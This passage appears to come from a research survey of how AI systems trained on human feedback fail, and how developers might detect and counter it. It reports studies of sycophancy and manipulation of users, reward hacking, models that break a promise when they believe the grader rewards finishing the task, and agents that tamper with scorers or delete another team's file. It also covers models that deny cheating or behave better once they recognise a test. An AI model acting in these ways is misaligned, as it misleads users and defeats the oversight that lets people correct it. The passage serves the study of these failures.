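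The researchers built the sycophantic chatbot for the experiment, so the results show that flattery earns better ratings, but not that training on ratings produces flattery. Sycophancy is common in released models, though. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the Reddit community had agreed that the user was in the wrong, the models still sided with the user 51% of the time.

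How a reply is written also affects how much it changes a reader's mind. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading an AI answer. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most, while very confident ones were less likely to make people switch sides. So a chatbot that gained from changing beliefs would not necessarily learn to sound more certain.

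Ratings from everyday use agree with the experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common type was distorted beliefs, and its severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three types received a thumbs-up more often than average.

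This is a correlation, and people who seek agreement may simply rate more generously. Sharma and colleagues add that some users may want to defer to an AI. They also tested a learned evaluator that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so it would not reliably counteract the users' ratings.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several personal crises at once. That is well below the 2% in the simulation, but the two figures measure different things, because a person in crisis may still reject bad advice. In a few conversations, the harm seemed to have happened already. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and came back to say they regretted it. Others had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Most of these users still believed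 the theories, so they would have had little reason to give a thumbs-down.

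## How easily each failure is detected

Someone who still believes a false theory can't report that a chatbot misled them, so developers need evidence from other people, better information or earlier records. The thought experiments that define the three failures can serve as practical tests, but some take far more resources to run than others.

| Failure | What developers must collect | What the test can miss |
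|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the evaluator | New ratings from people who have not seen the policy's work | Rare exploits, and exploits that disappear when people check |
| Misleading the overseer | Known answers, expert reviews or much more time per item | Errors that the experts share |
| Changing the overseer | Ratings from before the exposure, and a comparison group without it | Small changes, and changes that the chosen items don't bring out |

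### What the tests cost

New ratings are fairly cheap. At Lambert's price of about a dollar per label, 300 cost about $300. A common exploit such as padding would show up in the first few dozen. Rare exploits are harder to catch. If an exploit appears in one output in a thousand, a random sample of 300 will miss it about 74% of the time. Developers can improve their chances by having people rate the outputs with the highest model scores, where successful exploits should be concentrated.

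More ratings of the same kind won't expose judgement error, because the new readers will mostly miss what the earlier ones missed. An expert could instead check each medical summary against its study, but at two hours per summary and $100 an hour, 300 summaries would cost $60,000. Wen and colleagues avoided this expense by choosing tasks with known answers, but people also use chatbots for questions that nobody has answered yet. Cheaper substitutes have done badly so far. A probe of the model's internal activity hardly detected misleading programs, and public benchmarks failed to detect chatbots that had learned to target gullible users.

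Developers can detect a change in the overseer only by making a comparison over time. Suppose people who use a chatbot for three months raise their average rating of a fixed set of human-written summaries from 5.0 to 6.5, while similar people without the chatbot go from 5.0 to 5.5. The chatbot's estimated effect is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point. Without the comparison group, the developers would attribute all 1.5 points to the chatbot. They also need the earlier ratings to rule out that the groups already differed, unless they assigned people to the groups at random.

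Once a product is popular, people who haven't been exposed to it are hard to find, and former users are a poor substitute. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found through it.

### Why a satisfied overseer proves little

Approval is good evidence of quality only if people would not have approved a bad answer. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers contain a serious error, and people approve 90% of the sound answers. If they can see the errors and approve only 10% of the flawed answers, an approved answer has a 90% chance of being sound. If they can't see the errors and approve 90% of the flawed answers too, the chance is 50%, the same as before the rating. Changing the overseer creates the same problem, because approval then shows only that the answer meets the overseer's new standards.

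Watching what people do instead of asking them doesn't necessarily help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a simplified user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. A biased user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ therefore seems to succeed with probability

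ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a diner remembers every good meal as good, but also remembers half the bad ones as good, so that u is 1 and v is 0.5. To this diner, a restaurant that serves good meals 60% of the time seems good 80% of the time, and one that serves them 20% of the time seems good 60% of the time. An unbiased diner choosing between restaurants that serve good meals 80% and 60% of the time would make any given sequence of choices with the same probability as the first diner. An observer who sees only the choices, and doesn't know how good the restaurants are, can never tell the two diners apart.

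Intervening can help detect a bias that depends on what the person already believes. In one model of confirmation bias, people dismiss more bad results as their confidence in an option grows. If an observer arranges a long enough run of bad results, an unbiased person gives up on the option while a biased one sticks with it. But the method can fail for a fixed bias. For example, someone who overlooks some good meals but notices every bad one reacts to a run of bad meals just as an unbiased person would. Developers may also be unwilling to give real people bad results on purpose.

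### When an accurate evaluator gives no warning

Exploiting the evaluator seems easier to detect, since people reject the outputs when they see them. Developers often want a warning sooner, so they test the evaluator on held-out comparisons, which are human judgements they did not use to train it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) found that an evaluator can do very well on this test and still lead a robot badly astray.

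The simulated robots started from a policy that imitated recorded behavior. At each step, a planner generated 256 random variations on what that policy would do over the next 20 steps, and a learned evaluator scored these plans. The robot then took the first action of the plans' average, weighted toward higher scores. In a gentle search, higher-scoring plans got only modestly more weight, while in a hard search the best-scoring plan got almost all of it. In the main experiments the planner used the exact simulator, so errors in predicting the robot's movements could not explain the results.

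The table gives the true return, the total reward by the task's real standard:

| Task and labels | Imitating policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search using the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd workers' labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, crowd workers' labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
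| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With the human labels, hard search earned a return 76% lower than the imitating policy's. It never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the imitating policy opened it every time. On the hopping task, part of the loss came from the planner itself, because hard search did worse than the imitating policy even with the true reward. But search helped in a window-opening task, however few labels the evaluator had.

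Bakshi and Bose describe two patterns of exploitation. With synthetic labels, the robot arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the training data did not cover, and the evaluator's score for the episode rose while the true return fell. With human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the drawer's handle, and the evaluator's score for the whole episode fell as well. They think the planner chose plans that briefly looked good because of scoring errors, then dropped them when it replanned at the next step. They present these mechanisms as interpretations and have not proved them.

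Held-out accuracy ranged from 75% to 97%, and the evaluator trained on human labels had the highest accuracy but produced the worst result. Held-out comparisons resemble the training data, in which one clip is often clearly better than the other, but the planner has to choose among slight variations on a single plan. The drawer evaluator trained on 500 synthetic labels got 88% of held-out comparisons right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return across the planner's candidate plans.

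The human labels lacked information about close cases. The person labeling the 300 pairs couldn't decide on 55 of them. When the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result. With only the 245 pairs the person could decide, hard search never opened the drawer, even when every pair was ranked correctly.

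A better check is to compare the evaluator's judgement with someone else's on pairs of the planner's own candidate plans. If they agree on a share c of the pairs, and the scores follow bell curves, the estimated correlation is

sin(π(c − 1/2))

Agreement on 75 of 100 pairs gives an estimated correlation of 0.71, while agreement on 52 gives 0.06, which is too low to justify a hard search. Bakshi and Bose used the estimated correlation to set how hard the planner searched. When pairs were ranked by true return, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks.

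People found these pairs hard to judge, and the two researchers each called about 70% of them ties. When the same researcher labeled the evaluator's training data and made the comparisons used to check it, the planner relied too heavily on the evaluator and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher made the comparisons, the planner barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Correcting for ties also solved the problem. The original labeler can miss errors they share with the evaluator, so the test for exploitation needs an overseer who did not label the evaluator's training data.

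These experiments used small networks, and only two people labeled the data for the drawer and plate. Still, they show that exploitation can be obvious once it happens even if the evaluator's accuracy on old data did not reveal the problem beforehand. In the drawer experiment, anyone could see that the drawer was shut.

### Recovering what a policy has learned to pursue

New ratings can show that a chatbot pads its answers but may not show what else training has taught it to favor. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to infer the reward from the policy's behavior by inverting the exponential rule for a KL penalty. Their method assumes the policy reached its optimum, so the more training has raised an answer's probability, the higher that answer must have scored.

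The method needs only outputs from the model before and after training, not the original reward model. For each prompt, a new network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the model before training, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. These scores estimate the reward. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks each score down into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then flag the features that raise the scores of known exploits unusually strongly.

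In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered reward and the real one ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. New policies trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies, so a GPT-4 judge had only a slight preference for the originals. The researchers also measured how often the flagged features ranked a random exploit above a random ordinary answer, where chance is 50%:

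| Type of exploit | Original reward score | Simple rule for that exploit | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial flaw in the reward | 72% | 58% | 91% |
| Excessive length | 68% | 79% | 88% |
| Excessive refusals | 71% | 63% | 86% |

For length, the flagged features covered several habits, including restating points and adding needless caveats, which a simple word count can't tell apart.

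The method works only after training, and it needs about 100 to 500 labeled examples of the exploit, so developers must already know roughly what they are looking for. It also recovers an objective close to M, so a high score for caveats doesn't show whether people really like caveats or whether they should. That judgement has to come from the labeled examples, and if the labelers miss a persuasive falsehood, the method has no basis for flagging the features behind it.

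A policy may also hide what it is doing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models while concealing this aim, so that other researchers can test their auditing methods on it.

### Good behavior while being graded

Any test that relies on ratings assumes that the policy behaves the same way when nobody is rating it, but a policy that has learned to work out what its grader wants may behave differently then. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a policy behaves exactly like one that shares their intentions, so training does not favor either one.

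Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this tendency by changing what models believed about their grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

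Each copy then faced a coding task that it couldn't complete without a certain file-editing tool, after promising a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

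The right-hand belief shows how an ordinary test can mislead. If both versions had assumed that the grader rewarded honesty, the later one would have looked more honest, breaking its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier one. But its honesty depended far more on that assumption than the earlier version's did. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

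The two sets of documents put the grader and the leaders in conflict because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it after inferring that users like it too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, since models sometimes recognize such statements as a test. Prompts can still produce striking examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a late version of the model that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number in a prompt with a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones.

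Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known habits. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two of these models, which cheated on coding tests. In a test of coding style, one followed the grader's preference by a margin of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, the margin rose only from 2 points to 15. Models trained to please a particular party mostly showed the expected preference too, although one trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests.

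The method is better at finding this tendency than at ruling it out. A model may show no difference because it doesn't act on what the grader prefers, or because it failed to recall the documents. More capable models might also recognize the beliefs as planted. The evidence that training increases the tendency comes from a single run and mostly short coding tasks, and it does not show how the released o3 model behaves.

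Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that an AI that wants only reward could probably be detected at first, through experiments called "honest tests". It describes detection as less likely for related motives, such as wanting to be deployed regardless of reward.

### Measuring influence on people

A natural shortcut for detecting influence on people is to search conversations for manipulative language. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well such language predicts changes in people's beliefs. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

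The researchers then ran several published detection methods on every conversation. Scores for deception, manipulation and ethics were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the new belief from the conversation and the old belief. Their predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes, but even the best model was off by about 14 points on average. Finding out how far a belief has moved still requires asking the person before and after the conversation.

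Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, reached a similar conclusion in a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when the researchers told it to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other.

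The comparison group keeps the researchers from crediting the chatbot with changes that one-sided information would have caused anyway. But it can't separate manipulation from honest persuasion, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Someone still has to establish the truth to find out whether a new belief is wrong. The results also varied by country, with India usually differing from the other two, so a test in one population may not predict the effect in another.

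People are bad at noticing that they are being manipulated unless someone alerts them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface began pointing out manipulative tactics and the motive behind them to about half of the participants. Beliefs moved toward the chatbot's aim by an average of 3.3 points among people with warnings and 15.3 among those without them, a reduction of 78%. People without warnings rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 5.02 out of 7, compared with 3.51 for those with warnings, so a satisfaction survey of the unwarned group would have given the developers little cause for concern.

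The warnings were accurate because the researchers had the chatbot choose its tactics before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed those choices. A policy that learned to manipulate in training may have no such plan to display. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched either researcher's. Users' replies also gave little sign of manipulation. Even among people who received warnings, only 4.6% of messages challenged the chatbot's motives, while 40.5% showed no resistance.

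Large effects like this one are fairly easy to measure. Belief changes in the study by Shen and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 50 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference, but about 1,900 per group for a 2-point difference. A chatbot with millions of users could shift their beliefs by an average of 2 points, and most experiments would miss it.

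All three studies measured beliefs in the same session as the conversation, so they can't show whether the changes lasted. They also measured beliefs about the topic of the conversation, not about what makes an answer good, so they did not test whether an overseer's standards had changed.

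## How each failure grows with optimization, data and capability

A failure that is too small to measure today may grow as developers train policies for longer, collect more ratings or build stronger models. The table shows what tends to happen to each failure when one thing increases and everything else stays the same:

| What increases | Exploiting the evaluator | Misleading the overseer | Changing the overseer |
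|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Grows, and can eventually lower quality | Grows if the evaluator has learned people's mistakes | Grows if the effect on people raises the reward |
| Amount of human feedback | Shrinks | Shared mistakes remain | Can grow if the policy has already affected the people giving feedback |
| Evaluator size | Usually shrinks | Shared mistakes remain | Little direct effect |
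| Policy capability | Ability grows, but the tendency can fall | Ability grows | Ability grows |
| Knowledge of the individual | Little effect if the evaluator ignores who is reading | Grows where people have different weaknesses | Grows where people have different weaknesses |
| Length of interaction | More chances to reach unfamiliar outputs | More chances to make false claims | Grows, though effects fade after contact ends |

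The evidence is strongest on how optimization and feedback affect exploitation of the evaluator. Most entries in the last column are inferred from how training works, because hardly anyone has measured lasting changes in overseers' standards.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found a law for optimization but no equally clean one for the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Let K be the limit on KL divergence, L the number of comparisons and s the standard deviation of the answers' rewards. Let p be the probability that any given answer suits a given prompt, so that a larger p means more overlap between prompts. A policy can then beat the starting model's average reward by at most

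s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pL)))

The reward here is the one that the comparisons reflect, so with human judges it is H.

The lower of the formula's two limits applies. Both follow from the fact that the best of m random draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. A policy with a KL limit of K can do roughly as well as one that picks the best of e^K answers. In the data, L comparisons cover at most 2L answers, of which about 2pL suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those yields only an average reward, however the evaluator is fitted.

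With s at 1 and p at 0.01, the data limit works out as follows:

| Comparisons | Suitable answers covered, at most | Ceiling on the gain | KL divergence at which data becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| 500,000 | 10,000 | 4.3 | 9.2 |
| 5,000,000 | 100,000 | 4.8 | 11.5 |

At a dollar per label, the first increase of 0.6 costs $450,000 and the next increase of 0.5 costs $4.5 million. If a developer has 50,000 comparisons, letting the policy move beyond a KL divergence of 6.9 does not raise the ceiling further and risks overoptimization.

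The law treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated, so p must represent everything an evaluator can learn from one prompt that helps with another. Nobody can measure p directly from a real dataset. The slow growth is easier to test. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people to label pairs of answers. They then trained evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each evaluator, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

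For the smallest evaluator, a formula based on √(ln L) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √L and 57.1% for a straight line. But ln L explained 99.0%, so the results for this evaluator could not distinguish between the two slow-growing curves. For the two larger evaluators, √(ln L) fit significantly better than ln L. Changing about a third of the labels to add noise left growth slow but made the fit slightly worse.

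The study added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results may not hold for a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts. It also left tests with human labels and with trained policies to future work.

### Labels that repeat the same mistake

The ceiling applies to what judges like, which may include their mistakes. Suppose true worth accounts for 80% of the variance in H, and an independent error that all the judges share accounts for the other 20%. If both are normally distributed, then on average a fifth of any gain in H is judgement error. At the ceiling for 50,000 comparisons, the policy gains 3.0 points of true worth and 0.74 points of judgement error. At the ceiling for 500,000, those gains are 3.4 and 0.86 points.

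The extra labels raised the true worth of the chosen answers. But they also made those answers more misleading, because an evaluator that predicts people's judgments better is also better at finding answers that people overrate. If large shared errors were more common than in a normal distribution, they could account for most of the gain among the top-scoring answers.

With real judges, a larger evaluator would presumably learn their shared mistakes more accurately too.

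### Optimizing a model of persuasion

Few studies have optimized a model of human reactions and then tested the result on humans. One exception is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models.

The models argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The table gives the extra change in opinion, in points, that each factor produced:

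| Factor | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing in initial training | +1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.50 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Replies chosen by a learned model of persuasion, open models | +2.32 |
| Replies chosen by a learned model of persuasion, commercial models | +0.63 |
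| Information about the user | +0.43 |

Scale mattered, but less than developers' later training. Among models that companies had trained further with their own methods, the effect of scale was not reliably above zero.

To build the learned model, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the person's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. The replies that scored highly with the learned model also persuaded real people. For the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, this method raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

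The gain was less certain for commercial models. It was absent in one experiment (−0.08) and small in the next (+0.80), perhaps because these models write similar replies each time, which leaves the evaluator little to choose from. Picking from a dozen replies is also weak optimization. Stronger optimization might find replies that the evaluator overrates and people ignore, as happened with the planners that Bakshi and Bose tested. The evaluator predicted changes in opinion, not approval, so a chatbot trained for good ratings would learn to persuade people only where doing so earns better ratings.

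Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate. A policy rewarded for changing minds may therefore mislead people more as it improves, even if nobody rewards it for making false claims.

### Speed, time and knowledge of the person

By 2026, chatbots were more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The chatbots also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. Out of a £1 bonus, people gave about 15 pence more after talking to the chatbot.

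The chatbots' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also hardly noticed falsehoods, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their feeling that the other party had lied or made things up. A policy trained to persuade such an audience would gain from making more claims and lose little when they were false.

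Another comparison, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found an average effect of 0.203 scale points for chatbots and 0.135 for short videos of human advocates. This is weaker evidence about skill because only the chatbots could respond to participants, and in the 2025 experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

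Most of a chatbot's persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, people who returned five to ten months later had kept 1.9 points of an initial 12.9-point shift, or about 14%. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An annotator who talked to a persuasive chatbot once would probably drift most of the way back before the next round of labeling. One who talked to it daily might not, but neither study tested months of regular conversation. Both studies also measured changes in political opinions rather than in people's standards for a good answer.

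Personal information should matter most where people reward opposite things, as they did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, where a chatbot learned to treat gullible users differently. Facts about a policy issue may persuade most people, so a profile of the reader adds little. This may explain why knowing about the individual added less than half a point to persuasion in 2025.

### Whether stronger models cheat more

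A stronger policy can find flaws in its reward that a weaker one would miss. Training also affects whether it exploits those flaws, so a new generation of models will not necessarily exploit its rewards more than the last. Developers can repair faulty rewards, penalize cheating and train models to respect the purpose of a task.

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary.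 One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a file that another team was still using.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The strongest models are near the top of this table, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. The drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is more informative than the gap between companies because it compares successive models from one developer. The estimates are rough, though, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

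The test covers finished models doing set tasks. It does not involve a learned model of human approval, so it can't show how far M would rise above H if developers optimized one of these models against such an evaluator. It also doesn't measure whether people would believe a false answer.

Results from other tests are less consistent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents tasks with tempting shortcuts, found that exploit rates among 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9%. It also compared two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks, and the one with more reinforcement learning took shortcuts much more often. That fits the growth in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues observed during training, and it suggests that the kind of training matters at least as much as capability.

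Cybersecurity tasks produce far more cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Strict warnings cut the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in a British government test would not admit to cheating when asked. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra broke the limits of its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

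A fall in measured cheating can also mean that models have become better at recognizing tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) added one line to a task to tell the model it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

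On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest, which briefly misled the person checking the automatic graders into thinking the 10% was a grading error. The graders were right, because the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

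## Which remedies address which failure

Refreshing an evaluator corrects the errors that a policy exploits but can reward the policy for changing its raters. Freezing the evaluator removes that incentive but leaves the errors in place. Armstrong and colleagues call keeping a person involved a powerful way to correct a faulty reward function, but warn that the person's feedback then becomes something for the agent to optimize.

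### One round with each evaluator

The medical summaries used earlier provide a numerical example of this. Answer A is accurate and worth 8 points. Answer B is a thin summary, worth 3, that the original evaluator overrates at 9. Answer D is mediocre, worth 4, and persuades readers that good summaries leave out a study's limitations. Suppose readers who accept this claim give D a 9 and lower A's score to 6.

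| Answer | True worth | Frozen evaluator | Refreshed, 30% of raters persuaded | Refreshed, 70% of raters persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

With the frozen evaluator, training selects B and will select it again in the next round, whatever readers think by then. With a refreshed evaluator, the new ratings expose B immediately, and the winner depends on who the raters are. D overtakes A once it has persuaded more than four sevenths (about 57%) of them. After that, the policy writes more answers like D, which persuade more readers, and the next ratings favor D by a wider margin.

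One compromise is to collect new ratings only from people who have not seen the policy's answers before. They would give A an 8, D a 4 and B a 3, so A would win. This is hard to sustain because annotators have to read the answers to rate them, including D's remark, so developers would have to keep replacing them. If developers replaced half the annotators each round, the average annotator would have taken part in one earlier round. If they replaced a fifth, the average would be four earlier rounds. Outsiders also can't tell whether a reply gave the original user what they needed.

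Using fresh raters removes the policy's influence on H, but the rating form can still influence their answers. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people form many preferences while answering the question. For example, they favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and their preferences can change depending on whether they choose, rate or price the options.

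Developers could also keep the old evaluator alongside the new one and give each answer the lower of the two scores. Even with 70% of raters persuaded, A would then get 6.6, D would get 4 and B would get 3. This works in the example because only the old evaluator overrates B, and D's persuasion raises only the new evaluator's score. It would fail if raters turned strongly enough against A, or if the old evaluator underrated a good style of answer that was missing from its training data.

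Answer C would beat A under all of these compromises. C is the well-written summary with an invented benefit, and readers give it a 9 because they can't detect the error, whether or not they have seen the policy before.

### Helping overseers see what they miss

The direct remedy for C is to improve the judgement that the evaluator copies. Developers can give raters more information, such as the study itself, or a log that always records errors. They can have another model write a critique of possible flaws for the rater to check. Or they can set up a debate, in which one model defends the answer, another attacks it and a person decides who is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, since an opponent can quote the table that contradicts it.

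Even a weak critic can change which answer training favors. Suppose it alerts readers to C's false claim with probability q, and they then give C a 2 instead of a 9. C's average rating is 9 − 7q, which falls below A's 8 once q exceeds one seventh. But if the critic always misses some types of false claim, answers containing those claims still average 9, and further training will move toward them. A critic that raises convincing but mistaken objections could also lower A's rating.

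People can use accurate help well, as they did with the warnings about manipulation that Smith and colleagues tested in 2026, but nobody had trained the chatbot in that study to get past the warnings. Debate also depends on a judge who can recognize the decisive point. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the people whom chatbots persuaded hardly noticed falsehoods, which is a poor sign for debates where the judge cannot check the claims.

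These remedies do little about D once it has changed what its readers want, because those readers already know what the summary leaves out and prefer it left out.

### Asking about an action the policy did not take

If an action can distort the feedback that follows it, one solution is to ask the overseer about a separately chosen action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested this method, called decoupled approval, in a simulated world. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. The overseer scores the action it was asked about, taking long-term consequences into account, and training adjusts only the probability of that action.

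Suppose an assistant can either work or press a button that adds 100 to the next feedback it gets. The overseer would score working at 5 and pressing the button at 0, and the assistant does each half the time. Under ordinary training, working earns 5 and pressing the button earns 100. Under decoupled approval, when the overseer is asked about working, the feedback is 5 if the assistant has just worked and 105 if it has just pressed the button, for an average of 55. When the overseer is asked about the button, the feedback is 0 or 100, for an average of 50. Working leads by 5 points, which is the true difference, because the button raises both averages by 50.

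In general, the policy receives

observed feedback = true approval of the action in the question + distortion from the action taken

The two actions are independent, so the average distortion is the same whichever action the question is about, and it cancels when training compares the two. The proof requires the distortion to add the same amount to every possible answer. A chatbot that puts users in a generous mood might come close to meeting that condition.

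Answer D does not, because it raises the score of answers like itself and lowers the score of A. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". Suppose the chatbot writes D with probability q and A otherwise, and each reader then scores a separately drawn answer. A's average score is 8 − 2q and D's is 4 + 5q, so D scores higher only when q exceeds 4/7. Ordinary training would favor D from the start, since D scores 9 with the readers it has just persuaded and A scores 8 with readers who have just read A. This fits a suspicion, which Uesato and colleagues left for later work, that the method may still be safe when the policy seldom takes such actions. If the persuasion lasts, though, even a policy that rarely writes D will gradually fill the pool with persuaded readers.

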